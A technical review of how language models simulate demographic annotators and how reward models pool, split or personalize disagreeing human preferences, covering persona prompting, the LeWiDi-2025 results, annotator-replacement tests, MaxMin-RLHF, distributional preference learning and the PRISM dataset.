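*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used a typical persona prompt. The prompt describes a reader, for example as White and 35 to 39 years old, then asks how offensive a Reddit comment is and lists five answers, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. A practitioner can write such a prompt without any ratings from the group it names, but needs real ratings from that group to check the model's answers.

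A few-example prompt for a toxicity jury might list ten comments that one annotator rated, each followed by her rating, and end with a new comment for the model to rate as she would. Like jury learning, this requires a record of who gave which rating. But it doesn't require training an embedding for each annotator, so a new one could join the jury after rating a handful of comments.

Persona prompts and few-example prompts also produce different juries. If a practitioner reserves six seats for Black women, all six get the same persona prompt, so the model gives the same probabilities for each seat. Few-example prompts would differ from seat to seat, because each would contain a different real woman's past ratings.

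### The 2025 shared task

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions in which research teams predict human labels on the same datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The 2023 edition concentrated on misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, but the 2025 edition did not focus mainly on toxicity. Its results therefore show how well a system can reproduce people's readings of a text, but are only indirect evidence of how well it could reproduce their judgments of harm.

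| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| Irony | Whether a reply on social media is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase | How close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| Inference | Whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither | 500 | 4 |

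Teams could enter two tasks. In Task A, they predicted the distribution of annotators' ratings for each item. For example, four people rated how sarcastic "hi" was as a reply to a greeting, and they answered 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the correct distribution was 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3. In Task B, teams received the annotators' ID numbers and predicted each person's rating.

The organisers scored distributions on the sarcasm and paraphrase scales by Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For irony and inference, they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. They scored individual predictions by error rate for irony and inference, and by mean absolute error divided by the length of the scale for sarcasm and paraphrase.

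The table compares three leading systems with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer or distribution from the training data. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Dataset and task | Baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, distribution | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Sarcasm, individuals | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Irony, distribution | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 |
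| Irony, individuals | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase, distribution | 3.231 | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 |
| Paraphrase, individuals | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Inference, distribution | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 |
| Inference, individuals | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. Its prompt contains as many of an annotator's training examples as possible, followed by the new item. The team had also trained the language model on over 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement, and then on each competition dataset. The team found that including the annotator's own examples improved results greatly on every dataset, while demographics made almost no difference. Training on the competition data was also crucial for sarcasm.

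DeMeVa, which came second, used ten examples per annotator. Its results were more consistent when the examples covered the annotator's different answers than when they were chosen at random or for their similarity to the new text. In a toxicity prompt, covering the different answers would mean including comments the annotator found harmless as well as ones they objected to.

The gains over the baseline varied a great deal. On sarcasm, Opt-ICL's average error was about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. On irony, it predicted 71.1% of individual labels correctly, compared with 68.4% for giving everyone the most common label. No other team did significantly better than the baseline on individual irony labels. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the irony task hard, but the sarcasm data had even more annotators and fewer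 ratings from each (about 37 on average, compared with 186 for irony).

The paraphrase margin looks enormous partly because the baseline's error, 0.362, was almost the same as that of random guessing, 0.367. The baseline ignores both the text and the annotator, so none of these margins measures how much a system gained from knowing who was rating. Opt-ICL's experiment with and without annotator examples is better evidence of that gain.

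On the paraphrase and inference data, twinhter did best with the much older and smaller BERT. These datasets have only four annotators, who each judged hundreds of items and explained their answers in writing. The three leading systems all used these explanations. Ordinary moderation data lacks both advantages because it usually comes from many people who each gave a few ratings and no explanations.

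All three leading teams calculated the distributions from their predictions for individual annotators, so a system that imitates annotators can also produce a soft label. But a team called PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL for first place on the irony distributions without using any information about annotators.

Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition's results therefore support using a model to imitate a known person from their past ratings. The competition didn't test whether a model could stand in for someone it had no ratings from, which is what persona prompting is meant to do.

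### Do demographic profiles make the answers more accurate?

Early tests gave mixed results. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested demographic profiles with seven language models on seven datasets. The profiles changed the models' answers and could improve their predictions, but the study advised careful evaluation before using them for annotation. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) reached the conclusion stated in its title. Occhipinti and colleagues cite both among studies that found effects to be mixed, sensitive to the wording of the prompt and sometimes negative.

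In their own test, they gave profiles to 23 openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including newer ones such as OLMo 3 and Ministral 3, and looked at each group separately. Eleven were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests. They compared the models with 43,402 human ratings drawn from the data of *Beyond Demographics*. The ratings, by 971 people, covered the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments.

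For each text, the researchers compared the model's five probabilities with the ratings that members of the group had given:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lvert P_k - Q_k \rvert$$

Here $P_k$ is the model's total probability for the $k$ lowest answers, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group that gave one of those answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The effect of a profile is the score with the profile minus the score without it.

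Without a profile, all the instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black ones, by 0.047 on average. Adding a profile had almost no effect on these models on average across all groups and tasks. On offensiveness, however, the profile "Black" lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving 30% of the model's probability one answer further from what the group said. The profiles for Asian people and for women each lowered the match by 0.035, and the one for Black women lowered it by 0.087.

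The next table shows why. It gives offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column is the average change the profile caused in instruction-tuned models.

| Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
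| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 |

The models shifted their ratings in the right direction for Black and White annotators but exaggerated the difference, and they raised their ratings for women even though there was almost no difference to reproduce. Occhipinti and colleagues call this a shift towards a stereotype. Exaggeration doesn't fully explain why the match with annotators got worse. If the models had started from the average person's rating, a rise of 0.080 would have brought them closer to Black annotators, who rated 0.052 above that average. Instead, the match got worse by nearly as much as the ratings rose, so the models' ratings were probably too high already.

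The politeness ratings support this explanation. Models without a profile rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), and most profiles raised the ratings, which improved the match. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. A profile can therefore improve a score by correcting a general error, without adding useful information about the group.

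The average effect was positive for base models in every group, so the researchers suspect that instruction tuning causes the problem. Larger models were no better at using a profile. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own background, the effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups. Many texts had only one rating from a Black or Asian annotator, but the losses for Black annotators and for Black women on offensiveness remained after the researchers accounted for this. The test didn't include the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

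### Groups whose members all answer alike

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compares four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. It concludes that such models misportray groups and flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. It adds that prompting a model with an identity can essentialize people, treating the identity as if it determined what they think.

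One comment studied by Occhipinti and colleagues shows how flattening would affect a jury. The comment attacked religious male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle answer and one chose "very offensive". When the researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the profile of a woman, the model assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and 0%, after rounding, to "very offensive".

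If a program drew answers for six jurors from the model's probabilities, all six would find the comment completely inoffensive 35% of the time. If the answers were drawn at the real women's rate, this would happen less than 2% of the time. Four women are too few to show what women in general think, but the example fits the overall pattern. On a scale where 0 means all the probability is on one answer and 1 means an even spread, instruction-tuned models averaged 0.27 and base models 0.92.

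Sampling a model's answers more randomly would make them more varied, but it wouldn't simulate individuals who judge consistently. A simulated juror might be strict about one homophobic comment and lenient about the next just by chance. Real annotators have lasting habits of judgment, and most of jury learning's improvement in accuracy seems to have come from learning those habits.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

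Before replacing annotators with a model, a developer needs some way to decide whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, check whether the model or the person left out agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
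3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model did at least as well, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person did.
4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested value is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. If the result is statistically significant, the model beats this annotator.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

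On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt. The models date from 2024, and none of the datasets was about toxicity. Adding four examples with their majority labels to the prompt generally helped.

A model can pass the test while ignoring minority judgments. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the test measures agreement by matching labels, the ideal model always predicts the majority vote. Suppose five people, one of whom belongs to the target group, rate 100 comments. She objects to 20 comments that the other four find harmless, and all five agree on the remaining 80. The table compares a model that always copies the majority with one that always copies her, using an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

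| Person left out | Model that copies the majority | Model that copies the dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four | Model 1.0, person 1.0: model wins | Model 0.8, person 1.0: model loses |
| The dissenter | Model 1.0, person 0.8: model wins | Model 1.0, person 1.0: model wins |
| Result | Beats 5 of 5 and passes | Beats 1 of 5 and fails |

The model that ignores the dissenter passes, and its clearest win is against her. A perfect replacement for her fails.

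Calderon and colleagues note that a minority's opinion can matter in tasks such as labeling hate speech. They suggest giving more weight to comments that a single person flagged, giving higher quality scores to annotators from minority groups, or changing how the test measures agreement. None of these changes by itself would make the majority-copying model fail in the example. That model gives the same answers as four of the five annotators, so it ties with them under any weighting, and a tie is enough to win when $\varepsilon$ is above zero. But higher quality scores could let the model that copies the dissenter pass too.

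*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for datasets in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks that agreement within the panels doesn't fall too far. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Many of the models that passed increased agreement within the panels. This is an improvement if the person replaced was careless, but agreement also rises when a model replaces a consistent dissenter's label with the majority's answer.

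Omar and colleagues say that a model can pass the test without matching a smaller group's ratings, and they propose running the test separately within each group. This addresses the problem directly, but it requires ratings of every item from at least three members of the group. If a group makes up 10% of the annotators and five people rate each comment, fewer than 1% of comments would have ratings from three members. Omar and colleagues also recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, but agreement was just 0.17 to 0.20 among the annotators whom Chance and colleagues asked about slurs against their own communities.

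### A panel of models is not a panel of people

Some developers put the same question to several language models and combine the answers. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2024), in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds*, did this with four models on five subjective tasks in four languages. The combined labels were substantially better than any single model's, but even simple classifiers trained on human labels did better than every prompting method. Calderon and colleagues found that combining models worked no better than giving one model a few examples.

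Such a panel can reduce mistakes that only one model makes. But its members differ because companies built them differently, not because they have lived different lives, so four models from four companies don't represent four groups of people. The models can also share a bias. In the test by Occhipinti and colleagues, models from five different developers all matched college-educated annotators best when given no profile. Adding more of these models to a panel would make its verdict steadier without making it more representative.

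### The case for simulating a jury

A language model can label large amounts of text quickly, at lower cost, and without the fatigue that affects human annotators. It could spare people from reading abuse, which matters most for members of the groups under attack. A simulated panel may also be useful for a first look at new comments before a platform asks anyone to rate them.

One objection to simulating annotators is that a developer can't tell whether a simulated group is accurate without asking some of its members. Demographic profiles made the models less accurate about Black women's views of offensive comments, and only Black women's own ratings could have revealed this. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting should not replace recruiting annotators from the groups concerned. A model also can't supply the local knowledge or personal experience that makes a member's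 objection informative if its training text lacks it.

Few-example prompting is a partial compromise, because the ratings that members give to check a model can also be used as examples of how each member judges. Members would still have to read some abuse, but perhaps much less than if they rated every comment. Before relying on this for moderation, a developer would need to repeat the shared task's comparison on toxic comments and report errors for members of the target group separately.

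## Reward models that keep groups of annotators apart

Chatbot developers also merge many people's judgments, which affects how the chatbot answers every user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each reply, then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. An ordinary reward model has no input for who made each choice, so it learns one scoring rule from all the annotators together.

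### How pooled choices become one score

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores $r$ into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If replies A and B have equal scores, the chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%, and if A scores 2.2 points higher, the chance is 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

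Suppose that 80% of annotators choose A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% do so with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so the pooled reward model scores A about 1.05 points above B for everyone, including the minority who usually choose B. A model trained only on the majority would score A 2.2 points higher, and one trained only on the minority would score B 2.2 points higher.

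Training the chatbot can widen this lead. Developers usually add a penalty of strength $\beta$ to keep the chatbot close to its starting version $\pi_0$. The best chatbot under this penalty gives reply $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the starting version gave A and B equally often, the trained one would give A 74% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 89% when it is 0.5. With a weak penalty of 0.1, it would give A more than 99.9% of the time and almost never give B, the reply that a fifth of annotators preferred.

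### Pooling as an unannounced election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies appears equally often.

Borda count can go against the majority, and it rewards dishonest voting. Suppose three annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in all of them, for an average of 80%. B's average is 70%, so A wins. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A's average drops to 60% and B wins, although most annotators still prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

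Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to the person making it. The paper gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, and the other 20%, who are low-income students, gain 10. The average user gains 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grants. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained only 2 units, but the average user would then lose 0.4. The paper proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone. It also warns that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

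### The impossibility argument

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analyse what pooling does to each group. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the annotators and prefers A with probability $p_u$, the pooled reward model learns

$$p^* = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

The shares $\eta_u$ are the reward model's implicit jury. In the example, $p^*$ differs from the majority's rate by 0.16 and from the minority's by 0.64.

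The team then derives a lower bound on what it calls the alignment gap. This is how much better a group would do, by its own reward model, with a chatbot trained only for that group. With the constants collected into $C$, the published bound is

$$\text{gap}_u \ge \frac{C}{\beta^2}\,\varepsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are. Smaller and more distinctive groups therefore have a larger guaranteed gap. The final step of the proof contains an apparent slip. It inserts a bound on a distance into an inequality about the squared distance without squaring it, so $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should be squared. The corrected bound is weaker but still above zero.

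The paper calls this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model. But if two groups want different replies to the same prompt, no single chatbot can be the best one for both, however the developer trains it. With separate reward models, the developer can choose how to divide the shortfall between the groups but can't eliminate it.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues choose to protect whichever group is doing worst. Their method needs to know which annotator made each choice but needs no demographic information:

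1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' choices, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Score the chatbot's current replies with every reward model and find the group with the lowest average score.
5. Adjust the chatbot to raise that group's score, then return to step 4.

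Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to sort data into hidden groups. The last two steps pursue the max-min objective

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; E_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

in which the last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot.

The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Among the simulated annotators, a majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews very positive but left them long, while max-min training made them positive and short. This is an easy case because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

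The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. In one pair of groups, one group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the ratio was ten to one, its accuracy was 71.6% for the majority but 42% for the minority, worse than guessing. After four rounds of sorting, all the simulated annotators were in the correct groups.

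The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each minority's stated preference, chose the trained chatbot's answer over the original Tulu2-7B's.

| What the simulated minority wanted | Single reward, 10:1 data | Single reward, 1:1 data | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level answers | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Very informative answers | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

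Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize the gain over single reward models trained on unbalanced data. But the max-min reward models apparently learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. The average gain is about four points over that column and twelve over the 10:1 column. The test had only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points. It is also unclear whether the sorting would still work if one group were ten times as large as the other, which is when a minority most needs it.

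No real people took part in these experiments, and none of the preferences concerned harm. GPT-4 simulated each group by following one short instruction, so the groups are probably much easier to separate than groups of real people.

### What the worst-off group gets

In the example with replies A and B, suppose the majority scores A at 1.1 and B at −1.1, and the minority does the reverse. If the chatbot gives A with probability $q$, the majority's average score is $1.1(2q-1)$ and the minority's is $-1.1(2q-1)$. The lower of the two is highest at $q = 0.5$, where both are zero. The max-min chatbot therefore gives each reply half the time, even though the majority is four times as large as the minority.

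A member of the minority now has a 50% chance of getting the reply they would have chosen, up from 10% if the chatbot always gave A. The chance falls from 90% to 50% for the majority, and from 74% to 50% across all users. This result is defensible if groups have equal claims, but not if individuals do, because the rule ignores group size and would protect a cluster of 1% just as strongly. That cluster could be the people a reply demeans, but it could also be careless annotators or people who enjoy abusive replies.

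Random answers are especially unsuitable for safety. If A refuses a dangerous request and B fulfils it, a user who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting B at least once, so the compromise would heavily favour people who want the dangerous answer.

Max-min training makes more sense when a third reply is acceptable to both groups. If both gave a reply C a score of 0.5, the chatbot would always choose C, and everyone would do better than with a coin flip. Only some prompts have such a reply, so the method suits matters of style better than yes-or-no decisions about harm.

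Comparing scores between groups is also a problem, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score from the minority's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it would make the majority look worse off whatever the chatbot did, so max-min training would always choose A. The published algorithm compares the groups' average scores directly, so which group counts as worst off can depend on an arbitrary zero point.

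### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, keeps disagreement without identifying anyone. It predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. One version describes the range by an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and gives the chance of preferring A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

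where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The other, categorical version gives a probability to each of several possible scores.

The team tested this on a safety problem using Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. The researchers mixed the two sets of choices and hid which instruction each choice followed. They then ran the reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply higher than the safe one.

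| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the predicted range, close to the harshest judgment in that range. The improvement came from using this low score. Predicting a range did not help by itself, and the categorical model's average score did worse than the ordinary model. Using the low score also reduced accuracy on helpfulness by about two points compared with the ordinary model trained on both sets.

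This is the most direct safety result for any of these methods, but the hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people. The team also tested only the reward models, without using them to train a chatbot. If the method worked as well for groups, a reply that 5% of annotators found harmful would get a low cautious score even though nobody had identified those annotators. A reply that 5% disliked for any other reason would get one too. Like a soft label, the range doesn't show who objects, or whether the people who dislike A are the ones who like B.

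The spread can also be hard to estimate. A 74% preference for A fits either a lead of 0.64 with a combined spread of 1 or a lead of 6.4 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by adding coarse labels for the quality of individual replies.

### A reward model for each person

To predict what a particular person wants, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a latent variable, a list of numbers $z$ that the model infers instead of reading from the data. It plays the same part as an annotator embedding. A second network, the encoder, computes a probability distribution for $z$ from a few of the person's past choices, and the reward model then scores replies for that person:

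$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,z) - r(B,z))}}$$

Training rewards the model for predicting each person's choices and penalizes it if the distribution of $z$ moves too far from a common starting point. A new user can answer between two and eight comparisons and get a personal reward model without retraining.

The team tested the method with simulated users who each cared about one quality of a reply, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two kinds of user, the GPT-2 version predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With four kinds, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The team had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so a single reward model could hardly do better than chance. The personal model still did better when a quarter of a user's earlier answers were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information, and the personal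 model did no better than the single one.

Poddar and colleagues also noticed that reward scales varied widely between users, so they replaced each raw score with the average probability that the person would prefer the reply to other replies in the data. This probability is the person's Borda count, which always lies between 0 and 1. The same step would give max-min training a common scale, but it would treat a reply that mildly annoys one person and a reply that seriously injures another alike if each ranked last for that person.

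### PRISM: preferences with people attached

All these methods need data that links choices to the people who made them. Poddar and colleagues used simulated users because they knew of no large, realistic dataset of this kind. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) partly met this need with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census for age, gender and ethnicity in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

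After each opening message, a participant saw up to four replies from different models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Two thirds of the planned conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial subject. The dataset contains 68,371 rated replies, each linked to a pseudonymous participant number. It still overrepresents White, Western and educated people.

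Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test how the choice of annotators affects other people. They let each sample of participants pick its favourite model, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. Samples of 100 White participants picked models that suited the population better on average than the picks of representative samples of 100, but the average hid a loss for non-White people. In the American sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. Chance would be 25%, so participants shared some preferences, but no model was the first choice more than half the time.

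PRISM is less suited to measuring disagreement about a single reply because participants wrote their own prompts, so, unlike in DICES, two people rarely rated the same text. *PEARL* (2026) reports that participants' average ratings have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, but part of this must come from different prompts and differences in how people use the slider.

PRISM also has few choices from each person. *EXACT* (2026) reports an average of about 19.5 comparisons, and tested a baseline that trained separate adjustments to a reward model for each of ten participants. The baseline predicted between 49.6% and 58.9% of their choices, depending on the language model, which is not much better than guessing. A pooled reward model in *PEBS* (2026) reached 64% accuracy on 278 participants who were not in its training data. The two tests used different participants, so the gap doesn't show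 that pooling works better. But it is consistent with the results for annotators with separate output heads, who also had too few ratings each.

Some newer studies report results on PersonalRewardBench, which *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built from PRISM and a second collection. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which five language models disagreed strongly. Scores on it aren't comparable with the 64% above, and people may not disagree about the same pairs.

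### Whose preferences about harm?

There is less evidence from real people about safety rewards. Oesterling and colleagues compared the safety rules that annotators from different demographic groups seemed to follow. The groups differed over whether a chatbot should gently redirect a user, refuse outright or give practical advice, for example in response to misinformation. Some rules unique to one group led to the same label as another group's rule, so a difference in rules doesn't always change the label. The team doesn't claim that identity caused the differences.

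*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines how a developer's choices affect a model trained on varied feedback. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), it found that a model's behaviour can change depending on who the annotators are, how the developer handles their disagreements, which rating scale they use and how the model is then trained. This makes it harder to blame any single step, such as averaging, for the loss of a group's view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that reward models may have the same problems as hate speech classifiers trained on majority labels, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

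### An answer for each user or a rule for everyone

Poddar and colleagues' method is designed to give different users different replies. In the running example, the chatbot would give A to the majority and B to the minority, and 90% of users in both groups would get the reply they would have chosen. Nobody has to decide how much each group counts, so no jury is needed. This works well for the length or tone of an answer, which mostly affects the person reading it.

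Giving each user a separate reward model doesn't work when a reply affects someone else. A user who asks for help with harassing a colleague may be very satisfied with a detailed answer, but the colleague has no say in that user's reward model. A decision to remove a public post also has to be the same for everyone who might see it. Kirk and colleagues caution that some people's preferences conflict with other people's interests, and recommend that developers be open about individual disagreements before merging them.

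A shared rule requires weights. The developer can accept the shares $\eta_u$ that recruitment happened to produce, let max-min training move the weight to whichever group is doing worst, or choose a jury composition. If the majority gets eight of twelve seats and the minority gets four, the predicted preference for A is $(8 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1)/12 = 0.63$. With six seats each, it is 0.5. The jury favours B only if the minority has more than six seats, so anyone who wants that result has to argue for it openly.

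*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of a jury to reward models. Its first stage learns a small set of $K$ shared reward functions and describes each annotator by $K$ weights:

$$r_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(y)$$

where $v_k(y)$ is the score that shared function $k$ gives to reply $y$. An annotator then needs enough comparisons to estimate only $K$ weights, which makes sparse data easier to use. These personal reward models are the potential jurors, and two further stages, democratic filtering and jury adaptation, turn them into a common standard. So far the pipeline is a proof of concept.

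In 2024, Poddar and colleagues described the single Bradley-Terry model as typical of widely deployed systems, but public data can't show whether any AI laboratory now uses annotator-level rewards to train a chatbot it has released. *PEARL* notes, for example, that Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset doesn't identify annotators. A company could still keep that information and train on it without publishing anything.

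## What annotator-level oversight signals cost

It costs a developer more to model each annotator separately, in a reward model or a moderation jury, than to take a majority vote. More people have to rate each item, and each person has to rate enough items for a model to learn their rating habits. The developer also has to find members of small groups and protect what they disclose about themselves.

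### How to divide a rating budget

Tests of language systems have traditionally used few raters. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed experiments, from a 2019 conference, in which people scored systems' output on a scale. Of these experiments, 57% collected three ratings per item and 69% used 100 items or fewer.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated thousands of other ways to spend such a budget. The team, from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, wanted to know how many items $N$, with how many ratings $K$ on each, a developer needs to tell a better model from a worse one. The simulator works as follows:

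1. For each imaginary comment, draw the share of people who would give each answer, $\beta$, from a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. Draw $K$ human ratings at those shares, and $K$ answers from a model A that has learned the shares perfectly.
3. Draw $K$ answers from a worse model B, which uses the distorted shares $\gamma = (1-d)\,\beta + d\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is random.
4. Score both models against the human ratings, and repeat everything 1,000 times.
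5. Do the same with the two models' answers mixed together, so that no real difference exists, and count how often chance alone produces a larger gap.

A budget is big enough if chance alone would produce the result less than 5% of the time. Model B mixes the share of people who would call a comment toxic with a random share, which has weight $d$. If 30% of people would call the comment toxic, the random share is 90%, and $d = 0.3$, model B uses $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 48\%$.

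The team fitted the simulator to the Kumar dataset, DICES-350, D3code (an offensiveness dataset with raters from 21 countries), and two questions about a set of tweets on jobs. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. The table gives the smallest successful budget at $d = 0.3$ and the split of that budget that gave the strongest result. Accuracy compares majority answers, while total variation compares the full distribution of answers.

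| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: best split | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar toxicity | 2,500 | 2,500 items × 1 rater | 1,000 | about 8 items × 120 raters |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 | 500 | about 6 × 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 1,250 × 2 | 1,000 | about 7 × 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 250 × 1 | 250 | about 6 × 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 5 × 100 | 250 | about 1 × 240 |

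Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the work, conclude that developers often need more than ten raters per item and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if developers divide them well between items and raters. They recommend more items to test agreement with the majority and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

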